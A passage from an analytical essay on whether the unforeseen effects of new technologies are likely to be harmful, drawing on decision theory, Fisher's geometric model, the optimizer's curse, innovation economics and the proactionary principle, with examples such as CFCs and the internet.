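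The axioms also give little help when every option could have bad unforeseen consequences. All the options then fall into the bottom group, and the person compares them by treating each unforeseen bad consequence as if it were the worst foreseen one. If refusing a technology could also go wrong in ways nobody has imagined, the special fear of unimagined consequences is no longer a reason to favour refusal.

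The economists recommend this attitude only for what they call domains of unfavourable surprises, such as poorly understood risks to health or the environment, where a surprise can never leave people better off than no surprise would. They contrast these with scientific research, which aims to discover things nobody expected. It is reasonable to ignore good surprises in a domain that has none. But new technologies often seem to belong to both domains, since they come out of research and may also damage health or the environment. Anyone who places a technology in the unfavourable domain must already have decided that its surprises will be bad.

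### Putting a value on "none of the above"

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) offers a more flexible approach. It adds one item, "none of the above", to the list of possible outcomes and lets people differ about how good or bad that outcome would be.

Their example is a choice between two medicines for the same condition. Each may succeed, fail, or do something nobody has thought of. Of the nine possible combinations, only the four without surprises can be fully described. Patients have taken the older medicine for years without side effects, so the person choosing gives no weight to surprises from it. The newer one did better in tests but might have unforeseen long-term effects.

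Karni and Vierø show that if the person's preferences meet certain conditions, her choices reveal how likely she thinks an unforeseen outcome is and how much she values it. A low value reflects fear of the unknown and a high value reflects excitement. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The older medicine succeeds 60% of the time. The newer one succeeds 65% of the time, fails 25% of the time, and does something unforeseen the other 10%. If *u* is the value of the unforeseen outcome, the newer medicine is worth 0.65 + 0.1*u*. She should take it if *u* is above −0.5, which means she can choose it even if she is somewhat afraid of the unknown.

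This serves roughly the same purpose as E[S], and it lets people weigh unforeseen effects against foreseen ones, which the 2015 axioms don't allow. It is also useful in an argument, because an objector has to state how bad they think the unknown is. But the theory describes a timid patient and an adventurous one equally well, and gives neither a reason to change. Karni and Vierø connect the number with emotions such as fear and excitement, but a regulator deciding for other people needs a number that reflects what unforeseen effects are actually like.

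Karni and Vierø also study how beliefs should change when somebody discovers a new possibility. Under their rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, the old possibilities should all lose probability in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. If a patient gave a medicine a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, and now gives a newly discovered outcome 10%, the other two fall to 54% and 36%. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a more general rule, because a discovery can also carry ordinary information about the old possibilities. If doctors noticed a side effect only because so many patients were failing to recover, the chance of success should fall by a larger proportion than the chance of failure.

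A discovery can also change how much people think they are still missing. Karni and Vierø note that as explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions remained unknown, whereas the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA answered some questions and opened many more. Their model allows for either result. The discovery that CFCs could damage the ozone layer might have made people more confident about other chemicals, because they knew one more thing to check for, or less confident, because it showed how badly experts could miss a danger.

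Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, discuss the puzzle behind all of these models. People can't choose what they are unaware of, and each new possibility surprises them, yet they seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. A chemist, for example, expects fewer surprises from another batch of a familiar solvent than from a new class of compounds. This knowledge helps the chemist estimate the probability of "none of the above". To estimate how good or bad that outcome would be, the chemist would need to know how earlier surprises of the same kind turned out, or to understand what usually happens when somebody changes a system that already works.

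## Is an arbitrary change to a working system usually for the worse?

Many people think an arbitrary change to a working system is usually for the worse, because there are more ways to damage a complex system than to improve it. Someone who opens a running clock and moves a part at random will probably stop it. If a technology's unforeseen effects are like that random movement, people have reason to expect harm before they know anything about the technology. Persson and Savulescu's claim that harming is easier than benefiting is a version of this idea. Nobody thinks there are more ways to improve a clock than to break it, so this argument, unlike most arguments about surprises, has no obvious parallel argument for expecting benefits.

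### The medical warehouse

Kevin Corcoran, a consultant in healthcare economics, illustrates the idea in a 2024 post on Econlib. He imagines being locked in a medical warehouse with a stranger who is feverish, in pain and unable to communicate. Every drug is within reach, but Corcoran isn't a doctor and can't tell which of them would help. He thinks a drug chosen in ignorance would obviously be more likely to harm the patient than to help, because there are far more ways to harm a body than to heal it.

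Corcoran allows two exceptions, both where there are good grounds for expecting a benefit. A trained doctor may treat the patient, despite the chance of mistakes and unexpected complications, because the doctor can justifiably believe that the treatment is much more likely than not to help. Corcoran himself may bandage a wound or clear a blocked airway.

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a similar comparison in his essay "In Praise of Passivity", which the economist Bryan Caplan discussed on Econlib (2014). George Washington's doctors were respected experts who followed standard procedures, but their treatment almost certainly contributed to his death because, Huemer says, "they had no idea what they were doing". He thinks today's voters, activists and political leaders are in the position of medieval doctors, and would often do best to stop trying to solve society's problems. Corcoran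 thinks this goes slightly too far, because policymakers do know some first aid, such as stable laws and a ban on violent crime.

Both men were writing about government policy. In the Econlib post that preceded the warehouse example, Corcoran extends the argument to nature, citing the cane toads that Australian authorities introduced to control beetles. He holds that the more complex and interwoven a system is, the less likely unanticipated effects are to be beneficial.

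The warehouse is not a close match for a new technology, because Corcoran knows nothing about what his drug will do, whereas people who adopt a technology nearly always know its main effect. A closer comparison is a doctor with a drug that reliably lowers fevers but whose long-term effects nobody has studied. Corcoran's reasoning suggests that those effects will probably be bad, but the doctor may still be right to give the drug.

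The warehouse case leaves out a benefit of acting, which is that people learn from it. One of Corcoran's readers raised this point by asking what he would have advised medieval physicians to do, and what doctors could do today if those physicians had followed his advice. But people learn only if they check the results, and doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years without noticing that it mostly did harm.

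### Jonas and the bad forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979) that people should give forecasts of disaster more weight than forecasts of benefit when the stakes are very large. One of his reasons resembles Corcoran's. He compared an untried venture to a shot at a target, which can hit in one way but miss in countless ways. Evolution also misses most of the time, but its misses do less harm because its steps are smaller than those of modern technology.

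Jonas's second reason is that power has outgrown foresight. As the Claremont Review of Books summarizes his view, people's power to act on themselves and their environment grows exponentially, while their power to anticipate the results tends to shrink. Seemingly small decisions become common practice and have cumulative effects that nobody can calculate from past experience. His earlier essay *Technology and Responsibility* supports a duty to seek knowledge that matches this power. He also held that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or essence of humanity as a whole.

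The gap between power and foresight is a reason to expect more and larger surprises, but, like novelty, it doesn't make them bad on average. The ban on gambling with humanity concerns ruin, so people can accept it whatever they think about ordinary surprises. Only the comparison with a target gives a reason to think that surprises are mostly harmful, and it assumes that there is one target and that the shot goes in a random direction.

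### Fisher's geometric model

The biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher gave these assumptions a mathematical form in 1930, in a model meant to show why complex adaptations evolve in small steps. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) describes an organism with *n* traits, such as height or the thickness of a shell, each with one best value. The organism is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the best combination of traits is another point, at a distance *z*. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and helps if the organism ends up closer to the best point.

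For large *n*, the chance that a mutation helps is 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below *x*. The formula follows from simple geometry:

1. Part of the movement goes towards the best point and the rest goes sideways. Moving sideways takes the organism further from the best point, as walking along a tangent takes someone away from the centre of a circle.
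2. To make up for this, the part that goes towards the best point must be greater than *r*²/2*z*.
3. In a space of many dimensions, nearly all of a random movement is sideways. The part that goes towards the best point averages zero and typically has a size of only *r*/√*n*.
4. The requirement in step 2 is *r*√*n*/2*z* times this typical size, and the bell curve gives the chance of exceeding it.

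| Size of the change | 25 traits | 100 traits | 400 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01*z* | 49% | 48% | 46% |
| 0.1*z* | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| 0.2*z* | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5*z* | 11% | 0.6% | Less than one in a million |

In this model, an arbitrary change is usually for the worse, but the odds depend greatly on its size. The chance that a change helps approaches one half as the change shrinks, but stays below it, as Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) note in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*. A random change is therefore never more likely to help than to harm, even in a very badly adapted organism.

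Corcoran's claim about complexity also holds in the model, if complexity means *n*, the number of traits that a change affects. People also call a system complex when they merely understand it poorly. Quiggin (2007), in *Complexity, Climate Change and the Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes the two meanings using the solar system, which seemed to need elaborate cycles and epicycles until Newton's physics explained it. Poor understanding leads to more surprises, but it doesn't change *n*, so it gives no reason to expect a larger share of those surprises to be bad.

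The percentages measure how often a change is bad, while E[S] measures how bad it is on average. Suppose an organism's value is minus half the square of its distance from the best point. Then a random change of size *r* lowers this value by *r*²/2 on average, a result that *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses for traits of this kind. This average does not depend on *z*. Halving the size of the change cuts the average loss to a quarter, so ten small random changes do much less harm on average than one change ten times as large.

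The average effect of a change is less robust than the percentage of changes that are harmful, because it depends on how value falls with distance from the peak. In Fisher's original version, value follows a bell curve, which is nearly flat far from the peak, where an organism has little left to lose and much to gain. With 100 traits, a starting distance of 12 times the curve's standard deviation and a change a tenth of that distance, 69% of random changes are still harmful, but the average change raises the organism's value by more than a third. Similarly, a dying patient might reasonably try a drug that would probably make a healthy person ill.

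Fisher concluded that adaptation relies on very small changes. According to Nichol and colleagues, Motoo Kimura later pointed out that small improvements are also easily lost by chance, so medium-sized mutations are the most likely to drive adaptation. Allen Orr then found that a typical path to the best point consists of a few large changes and many small ones. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the large ones tend to come early, when the organism is still far from that point. Gradual change is cautious, as people who recommend it say, but a society far from its best state may gain little from steps too small to hurt it.

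### What aiming changes

Inventors set out to solve a problem, test their designs and throw away the ones that fail, so their direction isn't random. The model can allow for this by splitting a technology into an aimed step of length *a* straight towards the best point, which people foresee, and a random movement of size *r*, which they don't. With value again equal to minus half the squared distance from that point, the aimed step gives K = *az* − *a*²/2. If refusing the technology would leave society where it is, the random movement gives E[S] = −*r*²/2.

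Suppose there are 100 traits, the best point is 10 units away and the random movement has a size of 2:

| Aimed step | K | E[S] | Expected value of the technology | Chance that it helps overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 1.98 | −2 | −0.02 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.88 | −2 | +2.88 | 93% |
| 1 | 9.5 | −2 | +7.5 | Over 99.9% |

The technology breaks even when the aimed step is only a tenth as long as the random movement, and is almost certain to help when the step is half as long. But a longer aimed step doesn't make the surprises less harmful. In every row they do harm on average, and more than four out of five of them are harmful when considered separately.

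Inventions are deliberate, which raises K and so is a good reason to expect a technology to be beneficial as a whole. People often give this as an answer to the "more ways to break" argument, but it doesn't change the pessimistic prior about unforeseen effects, because nobody intended those effects.

Aiming can make up for surprises only up to a certain size. K is greatest when the aimed step goes all the way to the best point, where it equals *z*²/2. If the random movement is longer than *z*, the average loss from surprises is larger than any possible K. A society already close to the best arrangement should therefore refuse even a perfectly aimed change if its unforeseen part is likely to be large. A society far from the best arrangement can tolerate much larger surprises.

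It may also be wrong to treat the unforeseen effects of a technology as random. Chemists wanted refrigerants that would not react with other substances, and that same lack of reactivity let CFCs survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. The unforeseen effect was harmful in this case, but a useful property can also turn out to have other uses. Fisher's model does not account for either kind of connection between intended and unforeseen effects.

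### How close is society to the best arrangement?

Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, studied the effect of distance in a virus that infects bacteria. They compared parents with randomly chosen offspring in three well-adapted populations and three poorly adapted ones. Their best estimate was that none of the mutations in the well-adapted populations were beneficial, against 16% in the poorly adapted ones. The typical size of a mutation's effect hardly differed between the two groups. The 16% figure is rough, because the estimate for one of the poorly adapted populations was not significantly different from zero. But it fits the model, in that a random change was more likely to be beneficial from a poor starting point, though most changes still weren't.

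Conservatives have a reason to think existing institutions are closer to the best arrangement than they look. Edmund Burke, who attacked the French Revolution in 1790, thought old institutions contain the experience of many generations. He wanted people to approach a society's faults as they would "the wounds of a father, with pious awe and trembling solicitude", a phrase Corcoran quotes. If an institution has survived many shocks, some of its parts may be useful in ways nobody has noticed, and a reformer who changes them may remove that benefit by accident.

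G. K. Chesterton made a narrower point in 1929. He imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser person tells him to come back when he has found out what the fence is for. This is good advice about removing things, but most technologies add something, and they may damage things that nobody thought of as being in the way. Michael Oakeshott, in his 1956 essay "On Being Conservative", argued that innovation is certain to bring loss and only might bring gain, so the innovator should bear the burden of proof. The certain loss is of familiar things that people enjoy. People can mostly foresee this loss, so it reduces K and has little bearing on surprises.

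In Burke's argument, history works as a kind of natural selection. Bostrom and Ord examined the biological version, in which someone opposes a change to a human trait on the grounds that evolution would already have made the change if it were an improvement. They give four reasons to doubt this, and each reason has a counterpart for institutions.

*The environment has changed.* A sweet tooth helped people survive when calories were scarce, but it is harmful where sugar is cheap. Likewise, a rule that suited a farming village may not suit a city.

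*The trade-offs have changed.* A larger brain needs more energy and makes birth more dangerous, which mattered far more before plentiful food and caesarean sections. A society that once had to keep most of its children at work in the fields can now send them to school.

*Selection may never have produced the improvement.* Some traits are useful only when fully developed and are a disadvantage at every earlier stage, so they might require several unlikely mutations at once. A genetic engineer can start from the goal and work backwards. Improvements to societies have had even less chance to arise through trial and error, since there have been far fewer societies than organisms.

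Selection favours whatever spreads or lasts, whether or not it is good for people. A capacity for cruelty may have helped our ancestors spread their genes. An institution can also last because it serves powerful people, as slavery did for thousands of years.

Bostrom and Ord accept that the argument would succeed for a trait if evolution had time to find its best value and if its role, trade-offs and relation to well-being have not changed since the Pleistocene, the period when early humans evolved. They think this may well be true of the size of the heart relative to the body, but not of intelligence.

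Powell and Buchanan (2011) think that many philosophers who appeal to the "wisdom of nature" imagine natural selection as a master engineer whose designs are the best possible. In *Breaking evolution's chains*, they reject the evolutionary assumptions behind this comparison. Buchanan describes the picture, in words quoted by a critic in The New Atlantis, as one of "a delicately balanced, harmonious whole". He says that people who accept it are almost bound to conclude that any attempt at improvement will be a disaster. Powell and Buchanan argue that constraints severely limit the ability of unassisted evolution to produce what people rightly value, including their own survival, and that deliberate genetic modification can remove those constraints.

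Their criticism shows that organisms are probably some way from the best point, but not that an unplanned change would move them closer. Even a badly designed machine has more ways to break than to improve. Powell and Buchanan see some truth in appeals to nature's wisdom, and want people to develop rules of caution for genetic modification.

*The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* lists a single best point among the assumptions of Fisher's model, but there may not be one. Hwang and colleagues show that even when there is one best combination of traits, a limited set of mutations can leave an organism stuck at a local peak, where every single mutation would make it worse although some combination would make it better. Researchers have observed such traps. Nichol and colleagues describe 15 sets of measurements of how combinations of mutations in one bacterial gene affect drug resistance, and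 14 of them contained more than one local peak. A society can be stuck in the same way. Electric cars are of little use without charging stations, which are of no use without electric cars. A person who tried each change separately would wrongly conclude that the existing system was the best available, because improving it required both changes together.

The optimum can also move. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* reports that more complex organisms adapt in larger steps when the optimum moves, whereas they adapt in smaller ones when it is fixed. If a society stays the same while its environment changes, its arrangements will become less suitable, even if they were good at first. The status quo may also include constant change. Caplan says that Huemer's argument doesn't support the status quo in politics because constant attempts to solve society's problems *are* the status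 quo. Likewise, industrial societies have adopted new machines continuously for two centuries, so any institution that has lasted through that period did so amid constant invention, and stopping invention would itself be an untested change.

### When the argument holds

The structural argument gives good reason to expect harmful surprises when a technology disturbs a system that is already well adjusted to people's needs, whatever adjusted that system still works in their favour, and the unforeseen disturbance is unrelated to any improvement. The argument justifies refusing the technology only if the disturbance is also large enough to outweigh K and refusal would leave the system roughly as it is.

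The ozone layer meets the conditions about the system well. Life on land evolved under its protection, people still need that protection, and there was no reason to expect CFCs, which were made for refrigeration, to improve it. Somebody who knew this in the 1930s could reasonably have said that any unforeseen effect of CFCs on the ozone layer would probably be harmful. They could not have said whether there would be an effect or how large it would be, so they could not have compared it with K. The human body's basic chemistry is a similar case, so the argument is a reasonable guide to new substances that people will eat or breathe. This agrees with Quiggin's view that surprises are mostly unfavourable in matters of environmental health, though not in every system.

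The argument is weaker for a technology that mainly affects how people work, trade or communicate. Social arrangements are younger than bodies and ecosystems, and selection has tested them less thoroughly. Many also leave obvious problems unsolved, so a large K is easier to achieve. If a technology affects only a small part of life, its unforeseen effects will usually be smaller too. Similarly, Nichol and colleagues report that complexity slows adaptation less if each mutation affects only some of an organism's traits. If every affected trait shifts by the same amount, a change to 4 traits is a fifth as large as a change to 100, and in the model its average harm is a twenty-fifth as great.

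Solar geoengineering meets only some of the conditions. Its unforeseen effects would fall on farms and cities adjusted to a particular climate, but warming is already moving the climate away from that one, and geoengineering is meant to move it partway back. In the model, suppose warming has moved the climate 3 units and geoengineering would reverse 2 of them. K is then 4, and the unforeseen movement would have to be larger than about 2.8 units to justify refusal. If warming had moved the climate only 1 unit and geoengineering reversed all of it, K would be 0.5 and an unforeseen movement larger than 1 unit would be enough. The same unforeseen effects can therefore justify rejecting geoengineering in a slightly warmer world but not in a much warmer one.

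## Do selection, incentives and adaptation tilt surprises toward harm or benefit?

People choose a technology over the alternatives, develop it and test it before it comes into use, and its users can then keep it, change it or give it up. Each of these steps lets some kinds of effect through more easily than others, so unforeseen effects could be more harmful or more beneficial than random ones. The argument that there are more ways to break a system than to improve it leaves out these steps, because it is based on treating unforeseen effects as random disturbances.

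### The optimizer's curse

The option that looks best may really be the best, but on average its value is overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the errors in the estimates average zero, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its estimate is too high.

Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent errors drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty options, the expected disappointment is about 2 standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on LessWrong.

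The optimizer's curse weakens when some options really are better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the figures for this case because of an error in the original simulation. If the three options are spaced 1 standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (first reported as 0.22), and the person picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

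The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what projects of that kind are usually worth. Suppose the true values of similar projects follow a bell curve with an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *τ*, and the estimate *V* has an error with a standard deviation of *σ*. Bayes' rule then gives a corrected estimate of

*m* + (*V* − *m*) × *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

Suppose *m* is 0 and *τ* is 10. A careful study with a *σ* of 5 estimates one project's value at 15, and a rough study with a *σ* of 20 estimates another's at 25. The correction shrinks the first estimate to four-fifths of its size, or 12, and the second to one-fifth, or 5, so the project with the lower original estimate is the better choice. If the prior is accurate, the corrected estimates are right on average, even for the project with the highest corrected estimate.

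Some readers of the LessWrong essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. With this method, analysts can estimate the typical value and spread from the whole group of options. This works for a company comparing dozens of ordinary investments but is much harder for a technology unlike any before it.

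A technology can disappoint everyone who backed it without doing harm, and still be well worth having. Another reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* described ten boxes of gold coins. One was accurately labelled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but random noise had distorted their labels, the highest of which was 60. Someone who took the box marked 60 would get 15 coins fewer than the label showed, and 5 fewer than the accurately labelled box held, but would still be 45 coins richer.

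The curse can also occur without unforeseen effects. If analysts overestimate how much electricity a new turbine will save, they have set K too high and should correct it. The choice between technologies affects surprises only when analysts notice an effect in some options and miss a similar effect in others.

Suppose three technologies have the same obvious benefits, and each also has a less obvious benefit of 10 and a less obvious harm of 10. Analysts have an even chance of noticing each of these less obvious effects. If society picked a technology at random, the effects that analysts had missed would average zero. But the technology that looks best tends to be one whose extra benefit they noticed and whose harm they missed, so its surprises average about −5.6. These surprises only cancel the analysts' overestimate, and the technology is still worth its obvious benefits.

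Choosing the best-looking option therefore makes its surprises worse on average, but only for effects that somebody might have foreseen. Nobody in the 1930s could have ranked refrigerants by the damage they would do to the ozone layer, so this selection can't explain why the popular ones turned out to be harmful.

### What developers have reason to look for

Companies do much of the investigation into the new products they want to sell. They have reason to look for new uses, which can increase sales, and for faults that injure customers, so that they can fix them before customers complain or sue. They have much less reason to look for harm to strangers, which costs them little unless a regulator or a court steps in.

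Suppose a product has ten hidden benefits and ten hidden harms, each of size 1, and its developer finds eight of the benefits and three of the harms. These discoveries add 5 to K. The remaining two benefits and seven harms will come as surprises, with a total of −5. Most of the surprises will therefore be harmful, even though all twenty effects sum to zero. The developer's one-sided search changed only which effects people foresaw.

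Artificial fertilizer caused harm to people who neither sold nor bought it. Bocconi University's essay on technology describes the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. By 2000, half the nutrients in the world's crops could be traced to it. It took people much longer to suspect that spreading nitrates freely on fields would pollute water, feed huge blooms of algae and create "dead zones" along coasts. Farmers got larger harvests, while the damage appeared far from their land. The essay adds that those responsible for such harm have no incentive to pay for a remedy, because the harm is spread over a large population, so regulators or courts have to compel them. Even so, this unforeseen harm would have to be enormous to outweigh the benefit of the extra food.

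Incentives also affect which technologies people develop. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, models how the pursuit of profit directs research. *Externalities*, meaning costs or benefits to people outside a sale, can distort that direction. If two power plants produce electricity at the same price and one pollutes, buyers who don't suffer from the pollution give developers no reason to favour the clean one. Differences in *markups*, the amount by which sellers can charge more than their costs, can also distort research. Combining other researchers' data with rough estimates of these distortions, Acemoglu finds that they can be substantial in industrial automation, health care and energy.

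He calls this evidence suggestive. It supports a lower K than a product's sales imply, but it isn't specifically about surprises, since people foresee many externalities. To conclude that surprises lean towards harm, one would also have to show that the effects developers ignore are mostly costs, and developers have just as little reason to look for benefits they can't sell.

### Harms that tests miss

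Even an honest developer will miss harms that are rare, slow or thinly spread. If a product injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of finding no injuries, but the product would injure about 1,000 people if ten million used it. A two-year trial can't detect an illness that takes twenty years to develop. And if a product raises the share of people with a common illness from 10% to 10.1%, a group of 1,000 users will contain one extra case on average, while chance alone routinely moves the number by about ten.

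Tests miss benefits of the same kinds just as easily. A product that prevented one death in 10,000 would look useless in the same small trial. So the limits of testing don't by themselves make the remaining surprises harmful on average.

Selection, incentives and adaptation affect which harms people remember. If a product makes its first users ill within a week, the developer fixes or drops it and few people hear about it, whereas a product that takes decades to cause harm reaches millions of customers first. Bocconi University's examples include lead additives in gasoline, which stopped engine knock, and asbestos, which builders long regarded as very useful. Both later proved toxic. Serious harms from widely used products therefore tend to appear slowly, even if slow benefits are just as common.

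The argument that there are more ways to break a body or an ecosystem than to improve it still gives a reason to expect harm from slow effects. Short tests do little to weaken this argument, because they mainly screen out harms that appear quickly.

### Keeping what helps and dropping what hurts

People can respond to surprises once they notice them. Suppose each of a technology's surprises is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 if nobody responds. If users notice the bad ones and stop after losing 3, the average surprise is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 3 = +3.5. In this example, surprises would be beneficial on average as long as fewer than 10/13 of them, or about 77%, were bad.

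The arithmetic that made a stoppable trial valuable also applies when nobody plans a trial. Customers stop buying things that disappoint them, and cooks, mechanics and programmers abandon methods that cause trouble. They also copy what works. If the operators of Healy's nuclear plant discovered a safer procedure, other plants could adopt it. If copying doubled the value of a good surprise to 20, the average in the example would rise to +8.5.

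People who refuse a technology can also adapt to surprises, and E[S] is only the difference between the effects of surprises under the two choices. Suppose refusal would bring smaller surprises, of +4 or −4, and people would again stop the bad ones at −3. Refusal would then gain an average of 0.5 from surprises, so the technology's advantage would be 3 rather than 3.5. Adaptation favours the technology here because its good surprises are larger, while losses are capped at the same level for both choices.

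All of this depends on people being able to stop the harm:

| What happens to a bad surprise | Good surprise | Bad surprise | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users notice it and stop | +10 | −3 | +3.5 |
| Users notice it, but leaving costs a further 5 | +10 | −8 | +1 |
| Nobody can stop it | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| It grows to 25 before anyone notices | +10 | −25 | −7.5 |

The second row is a mild case of *lock-in*, where people have arranged so much around a technology that it is hard to give up. If a town's shops and jobs have moved to the outskirts because everyone drives, it is hard to live in the town without a car. A resident who comes to hate the traffic can't escape it by selling their car. If leaving meant a loss of more than 7 in the example, people would put up with the full harm, and the average would fall to zero.

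When people can't stop a harm, they lose the advantage of adaptation, but surprises are harmful on average only if the bad ones are larger or more common than the good ones. Delay can make bad surprises larger, because people adopt a technology for benefits they can see while its hidden harm grows with every new user. Bocconi University calls the rise of fossil fuels and plastics "the mother of all bite-back effects". Their harms became clear only after the whole world depended on them.

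When the harm falls on outsiders, people's habit of keeping what works can make it worse. Suppose factory owners discover that a new process saves them $2 by letting them dump waste that costs people downstream $10. This is a good surprise for the owners, so they keep the process and their competitors copy it. The people downstream would stop it but have no say. Users keep or drop a technology according to how it affects them, so harm to others goes unchecked unless a government steps in.

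Some harms also continue after people stop the activity that caused them. Australian authorities could stop releasing cane toads, but the toads already there kept breeding. By the time people notice such a harm, they may already have set in motion far more damage than they can see.

Societies can also look for a technical remedy when they can't simply stop using a harmful technology. The Bocconi essay concedes that a remedy may have harmful surprises of its own, and that some remedies become less effective as insects and bacteria evolve resistance. It adds that one country can deal with asbestos alone, but a global problem such as CFCs requires countries to cooperate. It still holds that fixing technology with more technology has worked "more often than not", and it recommends more technological progress. This is consistent with its claim that most unexpected consequences are negative, because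 people may repair most of the damage and keep the benefits. But the essay doesn't count successes and failures to support either claim.

### Benefits that innovators don't capture

Developers ignore some costs to other people, but they also fail to collect most of the benefits. When a company learns to make something more cheaply, it can take a larger profit, or competition can force it to pass the gain to customers through lower prices. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming had kept about 2.2% of the total social gain since 1948, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

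In his estimate, innovators keep about 7% of the gain in the first year, and their extra profits then shrink by about 20% a year as patents expire, rivals imitate them and better products appear. If an innovation is worth 100 a year to society, the innovator gets 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and about 4.5 in the third. Even if the benefits to society last forever, the innovator's profits add up to only 35. With future years discounted at about 9%, the innovator gets 2.2% of the total benefit.

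Nordhaus applied the result to the stock market boom of the late 1990s. The value of computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by close to $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which might have made sense if they could keep 90% of the gains from their innovations. Using his estimate of the share that companies keep, the increase should have been about $400 billion. He speculated that investors had overestimated how much these companies could keep. If so, many investors were badly disappointed by technologies that were very valuable to everyone else.

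Nordhaus's figure shows that a technology's profits can greatly understate its benefits. This is a reason to expect some good surprises, because a company that can't charge for a benefit has little reason to investigate it, just as it has little reason to investigate harm to strangers. The same incentives therefore lead companies to overlook both external benefits and external costs, and which is larger depends on the technology. The figure doesn't show that surprises tend to be good, because people may have foreseen most of the 98% of benefits that companies don't capture as profit, such as cheaper goods.

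The 2.2% may also be too low, because the total gain may be overstated. Nordhaus measured the gain from productivity figures, which, according to Bocconi University, are biased upward when a technology has serious harmful side effects. The figures treat clean air, for example, as a free input. Suppose the measured gain is 100, of which innovators keep 2.2, and uncounted harms come to 40. The true gain is then 60, and the innovators' share is about 3.7%. If the uncounted harms came to 120, the technology would leave society worse off by 20, but the innovators would still earn 2.2.

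Uncounted harms would have to be nearly as large as the entire measured gain to reverse Nordhaus's broad conclusion that innovation benefits others far more than it benefits innovators. The harms from a particular technology could be that large. According to the Bocconi essay, *The Economist* once asked whether anyone would have adopted the internal combustion engine if its price had included its full environmental cost from the start. We can't tell from productivity figures, because they leave out environmental costs.

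### The case for openness to surprise

Some writers think these benefits, together with people's ability to adapt, justify allowing new technologies by default. Max More set out one version of this view in the first draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, written after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, an organization that promoted using technology to overcome human limits. He placed the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology and asked them to count the opportunities lost by abandoning it. He intended the principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which he thought assumed the worst about technology and ignored the harm that restrictions do.

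The revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), also asks decision-makers to consult everyone who might be affected and to set a date or condition for reviewing their decision. Both versions say that people should discount a technology's possible harms according to how feasible it is to adapt to them. For instance, a harm of 10 would count as 3 if people could avoid 70% of it by adapting. More believed that a society that halts technological progress loses the chance to learn by acting, and that widespread precaution in the past would have deprived people of clean water, electricity and X-rays.

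The discount is sensible for harms that people can describe, but nobody can say how feasible it would be to adapt to a harm that nobody has thought of. More also ranks known threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones, which gives slow surprises low priority. Ozone loss, for example, would have ranked low until scientists established it. He does rank irreversible or persistent effects above temporary ones, but this helps only after somebody has identified the effect. His historical examples are all technologies with very large foreseen benefits, so they don't show how the unforeseen effects turned out.

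Other supporters of the idea put less weight on good surprises. In *The Technium*, Kevin Kelly stresses that inaction also has unintended effects, and that the status quo may have penalties that become visible only over time. An advocate interviewed in Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* compares the principle to "No pain, no gain" and accepts that some harm may be unavoidable. Someone could agree with this and still expect most surprises to be harmful, as long as K is large enough.

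In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy researcher Adam Thierer (2016) similarly argues that governments should generally let people experiment with new technologies and business models, and should deal with any problems later, unless there is a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He accepts some precautionary rules but wants officials to compare their costs and benefits first.

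Thierer's best example of a good surprise is the internet. Its commercial use was prohibited until the early 1990s. A 1982 MIT handbook told students that sending commercial messages over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer thinks the people behind the ban probably couldn't imagine what they were preventing. After the government lifted it, online shops, search engines and social networks followed.

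The example points to a bias in what people learn from experience. The victims eventually become visible when a government permits a technology that turns out badly, but nobody sees the lost benefits when it bans one that would have turned out well. The internet is an exception because the restriction ended and people could compare the results. A society that judged its decisions only by visible mistakes would become too cautious. This bias isn't evidence of how many bans were mistakes, though, because the disasters that bans prevented are also invisible.

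Thierer describes several technologies that caused alarm and then became ordinary. In 1858 the *New York Times* called the telegraph "too fast for the truth". In the late nineteenth century the paper complained about "Kodak fiends" who photographed strangers. People worried in the 1960s that transistors would lead to widespread secret recording, and in the 1990s that caller ID would invade their privacy. Thierer says people adjusted to each technology, often by developing new manners rather than new laws.

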